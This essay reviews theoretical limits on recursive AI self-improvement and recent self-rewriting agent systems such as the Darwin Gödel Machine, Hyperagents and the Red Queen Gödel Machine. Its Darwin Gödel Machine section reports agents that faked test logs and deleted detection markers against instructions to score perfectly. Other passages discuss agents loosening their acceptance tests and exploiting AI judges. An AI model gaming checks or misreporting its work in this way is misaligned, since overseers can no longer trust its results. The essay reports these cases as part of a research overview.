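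Wang and colleagues propose two acceptance tests. First, the new version must make clearly fewer errors on separate validation data. Suppose measured error can be off by up to 2 percentage points and a change must bring a real gain of at least 1 point. The agent then accepts a change only if measured error falls by at least 5 points, because the old version may look 2 points worse than it is and the new one 2 points better. Second, the new models must belong to a family of limited capacity that the designers fixed before looking at the validation data. With both tests, every accepted change is very probably a real improvement, even if the agent reuses the same validation data many times.

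Under this guarantee, the agent can make only a limited number of changes. If it starts with an error rate of 30%, the best model in the family has an error rate of 10%, and every accepted change lowers the error rate by at least 1 percentage point, it can make at most 20 changes. To go further, it needs a larger family or a smaller minimum gain, and either requires more data. Doubling the family's capacity roughly doubles the number of examples needed for the same accuracy.

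### Unbounded skill and finite capacity

On fixed hardware, the combined capacity is always finite. A machine with $n$ bits of memory can hold at most $2^n$ different models, one for each of its states, so their capacity can't exceed $n$. For a terabyte of memory, this limit is about 8 trillion, which is far too high for the guarantee to be useful in practice, but the theorem's condition still holds.

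If an agent that keeps adding memory could acquire any combination of an unlimited number of unrelated skills, its reachable capacity would be infinite, and no fixed number of examples would suffice for everything it might learn. It could still learn if its capacity grew more slowly than its supply of data, and Wang and colleagues allow for a capacity limit that rises with the amount of data. But the agent would then have a series of separate guarantees instead of one covering its whole future, and it couldn't tell in advance how many examples the next skill would take.

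The theorem implies that an agent that requires this kind of guarantee at every stage can't improve forever on a fixed amount of data, but it sets no upper limit on skill.

Many successful systems lack the guarantee. It is "distribution-free", which means that it must hold for every possible source of data, including sources designed to mislead the learner. Real data have a lot of structure, and Wang and colleagues accept that modern neural networks often do far better than such worst-case bounds predict. An agent might therefore exceed the limit and still learn very well.

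The theorem also assumes that all the examples are independent draws from one unchanging source, an assumption that a self-redesigning agent may violate by changing which data it collects or taking on new kinds of work as it improves. For example, a coding agent that has mastered small bugs will start getting large ones, and its results on old validation data will be a poor guide to how well it fixes those. Wang and colleagues say that such cases need different statistical tools.

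Their guarantee also depends on protecting the acceptance tests from the agent. An agent optimizing for a higher score has an incentive to loosen the tests, and any evaluator that guards them needs guarding too. Wang and colleagues don't claim to have solved this. Yampolskiy reports a similar worry from the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, that no higher part of the system judges changes to its top-level structures. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) takes the simplest approach and prevents the system from rewriting the part that manages its motivations. This need not limit the agent's skills, since a fixed proof checker can keep approving ever harder proofs, but any flaw in the protected part is permanent unless someone outside repairs it.

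### Whether the agent needs a model of itself

Zhang and colleagues propose that recursive self-improvement requires *introspection*, the ability to simulate one's own program. They conjecture that a system can keep redesigning itself without human help once it reaches a threshold like von Neumann's, and that below this threshold improvement stalls or errors build up.

They construct a program that does this by simulating its own code for a limited number of steps, scoring the result, and editing the code accordingly. The limit ensures that the simulation stops. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists. The program outputs a new program that can do the same, and Zhang and colleagues prove that a series of such programs can reach any program in a finite number of steps.

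The construction covers bad programs too, and the paper states that it doesn't guarantee any gain in performance, which depends on how the program scores and edits itself. Introspection therefore gives the agent something to evaluate, but the agent still needs a good way to judge whether a change is an improvement.

Yampolskiy doubts that complete self-simulation is possible, because a system would need all its memory to model itself, leaving none to record the result, and adding memory would only give it more to model. He also suggests that a system's understanding may not keep up with its complexity, so a system that could fully analyse itself at first could lose that ability as it improved. The memory problem does apply to a complete simulation running inside the system, but it is less serious if the agent models only the part it wants to change or runs a copy on another computer.

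According to Zhang and colleagues, current language models have only "quasi-introspection", which is partial and unreliable. The studies they review conflict. In one, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, which suggests some private access to its own workings. In another, which covered 21 models, there was no such advantage. Most models also can't read their own weights, which are far too large for a model to process at once. An agent that rewrites its scaffold usually doesn't change the model inside it.

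Zhang and colleagues also argue that a model can only know its weights approximately, because weights are continuous numbers and rounding errors would build up over many rounds. This argument is weak because a digital computer stores weights as a finite string of bits. An agent can copy those bits exactly, though it is harder to work out what the weights do.

The argument that introspection is necessary also applies only in limited cases. Zhang and colleagues prove that a self-contained program that can deliberately turn itself into any other program needs a complete description of itself, but an agent can improve under much weaker conditions. Evolution produced human brains without any organism simulating itself, and a coding agent can copy itself, change one line and run the tests without knowing why the change works. However, most random changes to a large program make it worse, so an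 agent that understood its own weaknesses could find a good change in far fewer attempts.

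## Where the knowledge for further improvement comes from

Even an agent that understood its own weaknesses would have to get the missing knowledge from somewhere. Suppose the coding agent realises that it keeps failing on bugs that appear only when thousands of people use a program at once. It could reread its notes, invent practice problems, or observe a busy server. Only observing the server would give it new information from outside. If the other two methods were always enough, an agent could improve forever by thinking alone.

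### Schaul's three conditions

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, argues that an agent could in principle keep improving by learning from its own output. Schaul imagines Socrates and a circle of philosophers who debate for thousands of years without observing the outside world, and asks how much they could learn. In the formal version, the agent works in language inside a closed system. An observer outside the system judges the agent's performance but can't pass the judgment on, so the agent has to learn from a substitute inside the system, such as a reward function or a critic.

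According to Schaul, the agent can then master any ability, provided that three conditions hold:

- **Feedback:** the substitute tells the agent enough to learn from, and keeps agreeing with the observer.
- **Coverage:** the agent's experience includes everything the observer cares about.
- **Capacity:** the agent has enough memory and computing power.

Feedback fails if the agent can score higher without getting better. Suppose a language model judges the coding agent's fixes and gives slightly higher scores to those with confident explanations. After many rounds, the agent writes extremely confident explanations but fixes no more bugs than before. Feedback can also be accurate but useless. If the agent is rewarded only for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, it gets no guidance until it has already succeeded.

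Schaul points out that coverage can fail even if the critic ranks every pair of behaviours correctly, because the agent may never try the better one. If the coding agent practises only on programs it wrote itself, and none of them runs two operations at once, it will never encounter a bug caused by operations interfering with each other. Capacity, the simplest of the three, can also limit progress. The team that solved checkers had the rules and a sound method in 1996 but had to wait for faster computers.

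Schaul expects computing power to keep growing, so he regards limited capacity as a temporary problem. With good feedback and coverage, only resources would limit the agent. This claim is unproven and rests on the record of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), in which quite simple methods have solved very hard problems given enough experience and computing power. It is also nearly true by definition, because if an agent in a closed system with ample resources can't learn some ability, we can always blame the feedback or coverage. The important question is which abilities a closed system can supply feedback for.

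Schaul found no existing method of training language models good enough for recursive self-improvement. Predicting the next word doesn't match what users want and can't take a model far beyond its data. Human ratings come from outside the system, and an agent can learn to exploit a model that imitates them. Schaul proposes replacing a single judge of everything with many "language games", such as debates or negotiations, each with its own rules and a score that is easy to compute. Something would still have to decide which games are worth playing. Schaul admits that if the agent invents and chooses its own games, no well-defined feedback guides the choice.

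### Games and proofs

Board games come with their own feedback. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess without seeing any human games, by *self-play*:

1. The current version plays both sides of a game.
2. The rules determine who won.
3. Training adjusts the program so that it favours stronger moves and judges positions more accurately.
4. The new version plays itself, so its opponent is always as strong as it is.

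Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* how odd it is that AlphaZero gained megabytes of knowledge about openings, tactics and the value of pieces, and played better than any human, when the rules of chess and its training method are both short. A closed loop can therefore produce real skill. But chess skill stops at perfect play, and self-play doesn't guarantee that a program will meet every strategy an opponent might use. Amateurs later beat such programs at Go with strategies that the programs had probably rarely met in their own games.

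Mathematics has no equivalent of perfect play in a game, beyond which an agent cannot improve. Schaul describes a hypothetical closed system that contains an agent, the proof checker Lean, a collection of theorems and conjectures, and an empty list for lemmas (useful intermediate results). The agent earns a point each time Lean accepts a new proof of a statement in the collection. It can also formulate lemmas, prove them and reuse them. As the list grows, the agent can prove harder statements. In Schaul's example, it eventually proves the Riemann hypothesis, and the observer then switches the system off.

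The checker guarantees that the proofs are correct, but not that the agent makes progress. If a second proof of an old theorem counts as new, the agent could collect points forever by proving the easiest theorem in slightly different ways. Nor does anything ensure that the lemmas it finds will help settle the Riemann hypothesis.

On 20 November 2026, two years after Schaul's paper, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more Lean than people have ever written, and that independent mathematicians verified it with several proof checkers the next day. This wasn't a closed loop, because Claude had learned its mathematics from human writing and a human helped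 direct the work. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. But finding the proof required no measurements, so a closed system would not have needed new facts about the outside world to find it.

### Training on one's own output

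An agent can also generate its own training data with nothing to check them. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, show that this gives it no reason to get better. Let $Q$ be the probabilities with which a model produces its various answers, and train a successor $R$ to predict samples from $Q$. The successor's average loss is

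$$H(Q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, R)$$

The term $H(Q)$ measures how varied the old model's answers are, and the successor can't change it. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $R$ differs from $Q$, and it is zero only when they are the same, so the best possible successor is an exact copy. If the coding agent gets 70% of its fixes right, the best successor that learns to imitate all of them also gets 70% right.

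In practice the successor learns from a finite sample, which makes things worse. Zenil and colleagues work out a simple case in which a model has a fixed list of possible answers and produces $N$ samples, whose frequencies become the next model's probabilities. They measure diversity as the chance that two randomly drawn answers differ. On average, each round removes a fraction $1/N$ of the remaining diversity. With 100 samples a round, about 37% of the original diversity is left after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500, and eventually the model gives the same answer every time.

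Researchers call this kind of decay *model collapse*. In the simple case, which answer survives depends only on chance. If the coding agent uses a brilliant method in 20% of its fixes and a mediocre one in the rest, the brilliant method has a 20% chance of taking over and otherwise disappears.

A little outside data can prevent this, even if its share shrinks towards zero. Suppose each new model is a mixture of the old model and a correct source, and the samples are large enough that chance doesn't matter. If the source's share is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1% of the original error remains after 99 rounds, and the error keeps falling towards zero. If the share is 1/4, then 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. The error disappears in the long run only if the shares add up to infinity, as they do in the first case but not the second.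 Zenil and colleagues also cite work in which keeping the old data, instead of replacing it each round, prevented the decay.

The calculation is not evidence against self-play. AlphaZero's training is a closed loop in the usual sense, but Zenil and colleagues use "closed" more narrowly, for loops whose targets, evidence and evaluator all come from the model itself. They exclude AlphaZero because the rules of the game determine who won, regardless of the program's own estimates, and they also exclude proof search with a sound checker. They and Schaul therefore mostly agree, since both hold that an agent can learn from its own output if something independent of its own judgment separates the good from the bad.

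Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in their survey. Self-training works for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and gets worse results elsewhere. They cite a study of nine models and seven language pairs in which models revised draft literary translations. The revisions were more fluent but not reliably more faithful to the original. The models mostly changed the text to match their own habits, regardless of what was wrong with the draft.

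The subtitle of the paper by Zenil and colleagues rules out a near singularity "without symbolic model synthesis". They define the phrase as building and testing explicit models such as programs, equations or causal theories. A neural network that does this qualifies, although the phrase sounds as if it excludes neural networks. They count Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra as moving in that direction. They rule out improvement by imitation alone, which few people now propose.

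### Mahoney's logarithmic bound

The computer scientist Matt Mahoney found a limit that applies even when the evaluator is perfect. As Yampolskiy reports, Mahoney considers an endless sequence of programs $P_1, P_2, P_3, \ldots$ in which each program outputs the next, and each scores higher than the last on some fixed goal. He measures the information in each program by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output.

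Mahoney's definition of recursive self-improvement, quoted in *Re: A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008), requires that the sequence receive no input after it starts. It therefore excludes evolution, human education and economic development.

The bound follows because anyone who has $P_1$ can rebuild $P_n$ by running $P_1$, then running its output, and so on, $n-1$ times. A complete description of $P_n$ therefore needs only $P_1$, a short instruction to repeat, and the number $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ binary digits to write. After a million rounds of improvement, the program contains at most about 20 bits more information than the first one, and after a billion rounds about 30, plus a small constant and a few bits to mark where the number ends. Yampolskiy concludes that very little gain in knowledge would be possible in practice.

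An example from Peter de Blanc, quoted in McCabe's *Re: Is there a model for RSI?* (2008), shows that Kolmogorov complexity has little to do with skill. A machine copies itself, and each copy carries a model number one higher than its parent's. The model numbers get longer, so the machines' complexity eventually exceeds any level. Their complexity grows about as fast as Mahoney's bound allows, but they never get better at anything. McCabe adds that a billion personal computers can do much more than one, yet have hardly more Kolmogorov complexity, since "a billion of these" is a short description.

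Yudkowsky makes the same reply on a larger scale in *Complexity and Intelligence*. He imagines a short program, of perhaps 400 bits, that simulates a whole universe in which life evolves, builds computers and does mathematics for trillions of years. By definition, everything in that universe has a total complexity of 400 bits, yet its inhabitants would be far better mathematicians than we are. In contrast, filling a computer's memory with random digits quickly increases its complexity without adding any knowledge.

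The example assumes unlimited memory and time, so we cannot infer from it what a laptop could do. But it shows that gaining little new information does not rule out gaining much new skill. Yudkowsky accepts that some limit remains, and expects that even such a civilisation could not solve the busy beaver problem for machines with 100 states.

Mahoney's bound matters for knowledge that has no short description. An agent can work out a million digits of pi from a brief formula, but however long it thinks, it can't work out a list of a million digits that somebody made by rolling dice, because the list contains far more than 20 or 30 bits that the agent didn't have at the start.

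### Facts about the outside world

Much of what an agent would like to know about the world resembles that list. The relevant theorem is the *data-processing inequality*. Let $M$ be an unknown fact, $D$ the agent's observations, $B$ its background knowledge, and $Y$ anything it computes from these, with or without random numbers. If the random numbers have no connection with $M$, then

$$I(M;Y) \le I(M;D,B)$$

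where $I$ is the amount of information, in bits, that one thing carries about another. So nothing the agent computes can carry more information about $M$ than its observations and background knowledge did.

For example, suppose exactly one of eight compounds kills a bacterium, and all eight are equally likely. Identifying the right one takes three bits of information. If the agent's records rule out four compounds but don't distinguish among the rest, they supply one bit. Like the robot sorting apples with a black-and-white camera, the agent can't get any further by thinking, and its best guess has a one in four chance of being right. Two laboratory tests would identify the compound, the first on a mixture of two of the remaining four and the second on one compound from whichever pair contains the right one.

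The bound limits the information in the agent's records, which may be far more than the agent has extracted. If the records included enough chemistry to predict which compound works, the agent would need only more computation to find the answer. Zenil and colleagues illustrate the difference with a long row of positions, one of which contains a 1 and the rest 0. With 1,024 positions, the full row gives the location of the 1, which is 10 bits of information. An agent with time to look at only half the row gets 5.5 bits on average, because it has an even chance of finding the 1 (10 bits) and otherwise only halves the possibilities (1 bit). With more computing time, it could get the remaining information from the same row.

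Finzi and colleagues turned this idea into a measure of what a learner with limited computing power can get out of data. They take all the programs that can predict the data $X$ within a time limit $T$, and choose the one that minimises

$$|P| + E\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

The part $|P|$ is the program's length, and the other part is the number of bits needed to correct its predictions. For the best program, Finzi and colleagues call the first *epiplexity*, which measures the structure the learner can find, and the second *time-bounded entropy*, which measures what looks like noise to that learner. With more time, the learner may find structure in some of that noise.

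They tested this on the same elementary cellular automata that Adams and colleagues used. A language model saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Under rule 15, which produces simple repeating patterns, the model quickly learned everything there was to learn. Under rule 30, which produces apparent chaos, it made no progress. Under rule 54, it kept improving as training continued and learned a lot of structure. All three rules are equally short, and the starting row completely determines the answer. An observer with unlimited computing power would therefore have nothing to learn beyond the rule, whereas the model learned additional structure under rule 54.

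The order of the data also affects how much a model learns from it. Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of chess games, placing the final position either after the moves or before them. Predicting the moves from the final position was harder, and with enough computing power the model learned more structure that way. An agent could therefore learn more from records it already has by rearranging them into harder problems.

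This answers the claim that a closed system can't learn anything new, but it doesn't show that the new structure is worth having. Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner can extract, whether or not that structure helps with any other task. A learner that masters rule 54 may not get better at anything else. Finzi and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that epiplexity grows without bound for some data, but the guaranteed growth is only logarithmic in the size of each data item.

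### Benthall's argument about prediction

In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) tried to refute Nick Bostrom's account of an intelligence explosion by arguing that self-modification does little to improve prediction. Prediction is part of nearly every skill, so if an agent can't greatly improve its predictions by redesigning itself, the improvement in its other skills should be limited too.

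Benthall models prediction with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis $H$ after seeing data $D$:

$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}$$

Suppose the coding agent thinks a bug is equally likely to be in module A or module B, and a certain test fails twice as often when the bug is in A. The test fails. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the bug is in A is now 2/3. Benthall considers four ways in which the agent could do better:

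- **Accuracy:** if the agent was only approximating the rule, it can get closer to 2/3. Once it calculates exactly, it has nothing more to gain.
- **Speed:** it can reach 2/3 sooner, until it hits the limit of its hardware.
- **Prior:** it could start from better odds than 50:50, but without more evidence it has no reason to prefer any other odds.
- **Data:** if a second, independent test of the same kind fails, the probability rises to 4/5, and after a third to 8/9. Benthall knows of no limit here, but the agent has to get the data from its environment.

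Benthall concludes that to predict better, an agent mainly needs faster hardware and better data, and that both may become harder to find as it improves.

In an online discussion of the paper, also titled *Don't Fear the Reaper*, one critic wrote that Benthall had shown only that improvement must eventually stop, which most people in the debate already accepted, and not that it would stop near human ability. Another pointed out that a human brain gave John von Neumann his abilities even though it ran on about as much power as a light bulb and had to fit through the birth canal. There is no known reason to think that evolution stopped at the best possible design.

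Another objection is that Benthall's model leaves out hard parts of reasoning. If reasoning were just Bayes' rule, people would differ only in their speed and their data. In the example, the hard part was thinking of modules A and B as possible causes and estimating how often the test fails in each case, but Benthall's agent is given both. A real agent has to find good approximations with little memory and time, and redesign could make it much better at that. The claim about priors is also partly a matter of definition, since anything that gave the agent a good reason to change its prior would count as data.

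The critics also doubted that data would be scarce, because an agent with internet access could process only a small part of what is there in any reasonable time. This is a good reply about the early stages, but it is weaker for an agent that has to improve forever, since the internet is finite and much of it is repetitive.

Benthall admits that the argument is not decisive. It is an argument against explosive growth, and one of its models allows unbounded growth. That model assumes that the difficulty of further improvement rises in proportion to intelligence, so intelligence increases at a nearly constant rate and eventually exceeds any given level without an explosion.

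### Skills that need experiments

An agent can get better at Go, at proving theorems, or at making a program run faster on its own computer without experiments, because it can check its results using the rules, a proof checker or a clock. It needs experiments when success depends on facts that its records don't contain or imply, such as whether a new drug damages the liver, how a material wears after years of use, or what customers will ask for next spring. A simulation can replace some of these experiments, but only if the agent knows the relevant laws and starting conditions well enough and has enough computing power. A simulation can't, for example, reveal a side effect that depends on a chemical reaction nobody has discovered.

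An agent with sensors and a laboratory can do such experiments without human help, and its loop is no longer closed when it does. Zenil and colleagues are concerned about a lack of evidence rather than a lack of human involvement. They add that an agent doing science has to decide what to measure, which instruments to build and which results are measurement errors, so it can't simply maximise a fixed score as AlphaZero does.

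Faster thinking shortens the design and analysis of experiments, but not the time they take to run. Suppose each round of improvement takes 30 days of design and analysis and 60 days of experiments. If the agent redesigns itself to think a thousand times faster, the 30 days shrink to 43 minutes, but the round still takes just over 60 days, so the whole process is only about 1.5 times as fast. The agent could run many experiments at once, but not if each one depends on the result of the last.

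Even so, slow experiments don't impose a maximum level of skill. With 60-day rounds, an agent whose skill doubled every round would improve about 64-fold in a year and could eventually pass any level. But formulas that predict infinite skill by a definite date require infinitely many rounds in a finite time, which is impossible if each round takes 60 days. The agent's growth could be explosive only if the percentage gain per round kept increasing.

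The delay also affects AI research, even though its experiments run on computers. Forethought's *Will AI R and D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* identifies two main obstacles to rapid improvement through software alone: the months needed to train each new generation of AI and the limited computing power for running experiments in parallel. It argues that both could plausibly be overcome, because better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past.

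Biology offers fewer such shortcuts. Learning whether a treatment prevents heart attacks over five years takes five years. A better agent might choose a more promising treatment, or find a change in the blood after a month that predicts the result. But to confirm that the change predicts heart attacks, it needs data from patients already followed for five years.

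## What programs that rewrite themselves have achieved

Most attempts at recursive self-improvement have been in software, because a coding agent can test a change to its own code within hours. One early attempt was STOP (2024), a short program that uses a language model to improve other programs. Its designers then ran it on its own code. According to *Dalek* (2026), a paper on how agents form successors, STOP's average results rose from round to round with GPT-4 and fell with weaker models. The procedure was the same in both cases and never changed the language model itself.

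Later systems can rewrite much more of themselves. To judge whether any of them could lead to unbounded skill, we need to know whether the gains continued or levelled off, whether the systems improved faster in later rounds than in earlier ones, and who set the goal.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The original Gödel machine makes a change only after proving that it is worthwhile. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs with tests. Their system starts from one simple coding agent, which consists of a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. Each round goes as follows:

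1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but it can pick any of them.
2. The parent reads the records of its own test results, proposes one new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks, and more if it does well.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

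After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks it was tested on from SWE-bench, a set of real bugs and requests from Python projects, compared with 20% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38%. But the system had used those same tasks to choose which agents to modify, which favours agents that scored well by chance. On the full Polyglot set, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench figure is probably a little high for the same reason.

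The transfer tests are better evidence because they used tasks that were not part of the search. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score. The agent from the Polyglot run improved less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the first agent's 20.0%. The new features also helped a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 59.5% of a SWE-bench sample with the evolved scaffold and 19.0% with the first agent's.

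A human engineer might have added most of these features. The agent learned to view a few lines of a file instead of all of it, to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best, and to take account of its earlier attempts. The resulting agent was about as good as the best open-source agents that people had designed, but worse than the best commercial ones.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed. In one version, the original agent wrote all the changes, so improved agents never produced further improvements. Its scores rose early and soon flattened, which suggests that the full system's gains came partly from recursion. Another version had no archive, so each new agent built on the latest one, and a single bad change held back everything after it. The full system could go back and try another branch. Two ancestors of its best agent on SWE-bench scored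 worse than their own parents.

One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost a lot in model fees. It is an open question whether the agents would have kept improving in a longer run, and the paper doesn't show that later rounds gained more than earlier ones. People chose the benchmarks, the model and the rules for the archive, and the agents couldn't change any of them.

Self-rewriting programs have also found ways to cheat. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by the company that co-developed the system, describes an agent that was supposed to run tests but instead wrote a fake log showing that they had all passed. It later read the log and treated the result as genuine. The researchers asked the system to reduce such fabrications and scored it with a program that looked for special markers in the agent's output. Some versions solved the problem honestly. Others deleted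 the markers, against explicit instructions, and one got a perfect score. The researchers noticed because the archive kept a record of every change.

The design also assumes that an agent better at coding tasks will be better at improving itself. A successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, drops this assumption. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that it evaluates an agent by all its descendants, because an agent with a mediocre score may still produce excellent descendants.

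### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents couldn't edit one important part of the system, a hand-written procedure that turned test results into an instruction about what to change next. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that part editable too. A *hyperagent* is a single program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself.

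They tested it on two tasks at once. One was to predict whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper. The other was to write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot, to walk during the search and to raise its body as high as possible in the final test. After 100 rounds, the median scores across five runs were 0.71 on the papers and 0.37 on the robot, compared with 0.63 and 0.35 for existing solutions written by people. When the meta agent could not change, the scores were 0 and 0.21.

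The first agent scored 0 on the papers because it gave its answers in the wrong format, not because its underlying model had no knowledge of papers. Part of the early gain therefore came from learning the correct format. On coding, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7% on Polyglot, but they had no clear advantage over the older system, whose fixed procedure already worked well there.

Some of the meta agents built themselves a log that compared scores across generations and a memory that stored their conclusions and plans. In one entry, a meta agent noted that its latest reviewer accepted 94% of papers because it had over-corrected for an earlier version that was too harsh.

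Zhang and colleagues tested whether the meta agents had become better improvers in general by giving them a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They stopped the meta agents from changing further and gave each one 50 rounds to produce a good grader. This is close to the controlled comparison that Han and colleagues call for.

| Meta agent | Task agent at the start | Median gain in grading score |
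|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.00 |
| Original | Transferred | 0.10 |
| Transferred | Original | 0.62 |
| Transferred | Transferred | 0.63 |

The improved procedure transferred, and almost all of the benefit came from the meta agent. This is some of the clearest evidence so far that a program can get better at improving programs. The size of the gain is harder to interpret because the answer format again caused the original task agent to start at 0. An improver that had learned to check the format first would have a large advantage even if it were no better at designing graders.

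The advantage also didn't last in a longer experiment, where the meta agents could keep changing themselves for 200 rounds. Those with earlier experience reached 0.64 and those starting from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that could easily be chance. Experience helped the hyperagents find a good grader sooner, but there is little sign that it helped them find a better one. They hadn't reached the limit of the task, since a run that the researchers started from a human-designed grader raised its score from 0.67 to 0.70.

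Zhang and colleagues say that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". In the main experiments, people fixed the model, the tasks, the scoring and the rule for choosing parents.

One possible reason for such plateaus is that the agents run out of useful changes. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that an agent limited to a fixed set of possible changes will eventually stop gaining from self-revision, and that its progress can keep accelerating only if new kinds of change keep becoming possible. In its account, a better scaffold lets the same model do more but doesn't improve the model itself. An agent with a frozen model may therefore still have room to improve, because a new tool can make further changes possible, but it will gain only if some of those changes are useful.

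### Changing the test along with the agent

In July 2026, the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* described a new method for addressing a different cause of plateaus. According to Alex Iacob, the lead researcher, the test used to score a self-rewriting agent becomes "a ceiling the agent cannot climb past". This is true of a test with a top score or a judge with a weakness the agent can learn to exploit, but not of a proof checker.

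Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, let the evaluator improve too. Their search creates both task agents and evaluators. One frozen evaluator scores all the agents for a set period, after which a rival evaluator can replace it. In the basic method, the rival has to do better on a fixed set of examples labelled by people or tests. After a replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, since scores from different evaluators aren't comparable.

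One trial kept the same AI reviewer throughout and showed the problem that replacing the reviewer is meant to prevent. An agent wrote scientific papers for this reviewer, which by the end accepted all 75 papers in the validation set. The reviewer agreed with human decisions on real papers only 78% of the time. Once it accepted everything, its scores could no longer help the agent improve.

The largest coding experiment used DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Here the benchmark's own tests already gave a reliable score, and the evolving evaluator was an extra code reviewer. For comparison, the researchers ran a similar search with a fixed evaluator. The table shows the percentage of held-out tasks solved at three settings of the model's reasoning effort:

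| Coding agent | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in a standard scaffold | 68.8 | 76.8 | 83.0 |
| Best agent with a fixed evaluator | 75.0 | 78.6 | 82.1 |
| Best agent with a changing evaluator | 82.1 | 85.7 | 85.7 |

The new method's headline advantage is only two tasks, with 23 of the 28 held-out tasks solved (82.1%) compared with 21 (75.0%). On Polyglot, it solved three more of the 166 tasks (71.7% compared with 69.9%). Both differences favor the new method, but neither is large enough to rule out luck. At low effort, the evolved scaffold also improved performance about as much as switching the unmodified agent to high effort.

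The new search kept finding better coders for longer than the fixed-evaluator search did, but it also levelled off. It had used about 590 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes, with output weighted more heavily) when it produced its best coder, and about 2.9 billion by the end. Testing accounted for most of the difference, but the search also used about half of its tokens for writing new agents after it had produced its best coder. The paper doesn't report that improvement sped up. In its announcement, the university calls the work preliminary and says that longer searches are needed.

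A changing evaluator matters more for tasks that lack a reliable test. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers written by the new method's best agent, compared with 21.8% for the agent from the fixed-evaluator search. No person read the papers, and one of the four reviewers came from the new method itself. In proof writing, a grader that had evolved alongside the method's best prover changed which system scored higher. With that grader included, the prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7, and a system that people had designed for Olympiad problems averaged 4.07. Without it, the scores were 4.03 and 4.08, respectively.

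Iacob and colleagues corrected one bias in the AI reviewers. The best reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers up to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. The new method collected AI-written papers that an outgoing reviewer had accepted and rewarded its successors for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates, but it agreed with the human decisions on only 80% of papers, compared with 88% for the biased reviewer.

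In the robot experiment, they also made the task harder during the search by putting growing obstacles in front of the walking robot. All five runs with obstacles produced a reward designer whose robots could jump, compared with three of five without. Each run cost about $24 to $27 at list prices. They estimate that the equivalent Hyperagents run, which used a more expensive model, cost about $104.

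People still set the goal. The evaluators change, and in some experiments the search also changes part of the material used to choose them, by adding outputs that an earlier evaluator accepted. But people decided in advance on the labelled examples, the program that keeps the scores, and the rule that rewards evaluators for rejecting the added outputs, and these stay fixed. If neither the labelled examples nor the added outputs include a paper with a certain kind of flaw, the search doesn't directly favour evaluators that can spot it.

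### A system that trains models

None of these agents changed the weights of the model inside it. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that ran *post-training*, the further training that makes a general language model good at particular work. The system trained a 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA model to solve logic puzzles for a public competition. People prepared the starting setup, then took no part until the final entry.

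Each round used eight identical coding agents. One repeated the standard training recipe to show how much scores varied by chance. The others each explored a different kind of change, such as a new mixture of training data. The agents launched the training runs, fixed failures and wrote up the results. Another agent then rewrote the instructions for the next round. An earlier design, in which specialist agents passed work to each other like a human research team, had failed because accidental changes built up along with the intended ones.

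| Round | Internal test score | Competition score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry scored 0.87, and the system ranked eighth among roughly 4,000 entries on 1 June 2026. The system's score rose by 0.02 in each of the first two rounds and by 0.01 in each of the last two, so the gains did not accelerate. Four rounds are too few to tell whether the score was levelling off, especially with scores rounded to two decimal places.

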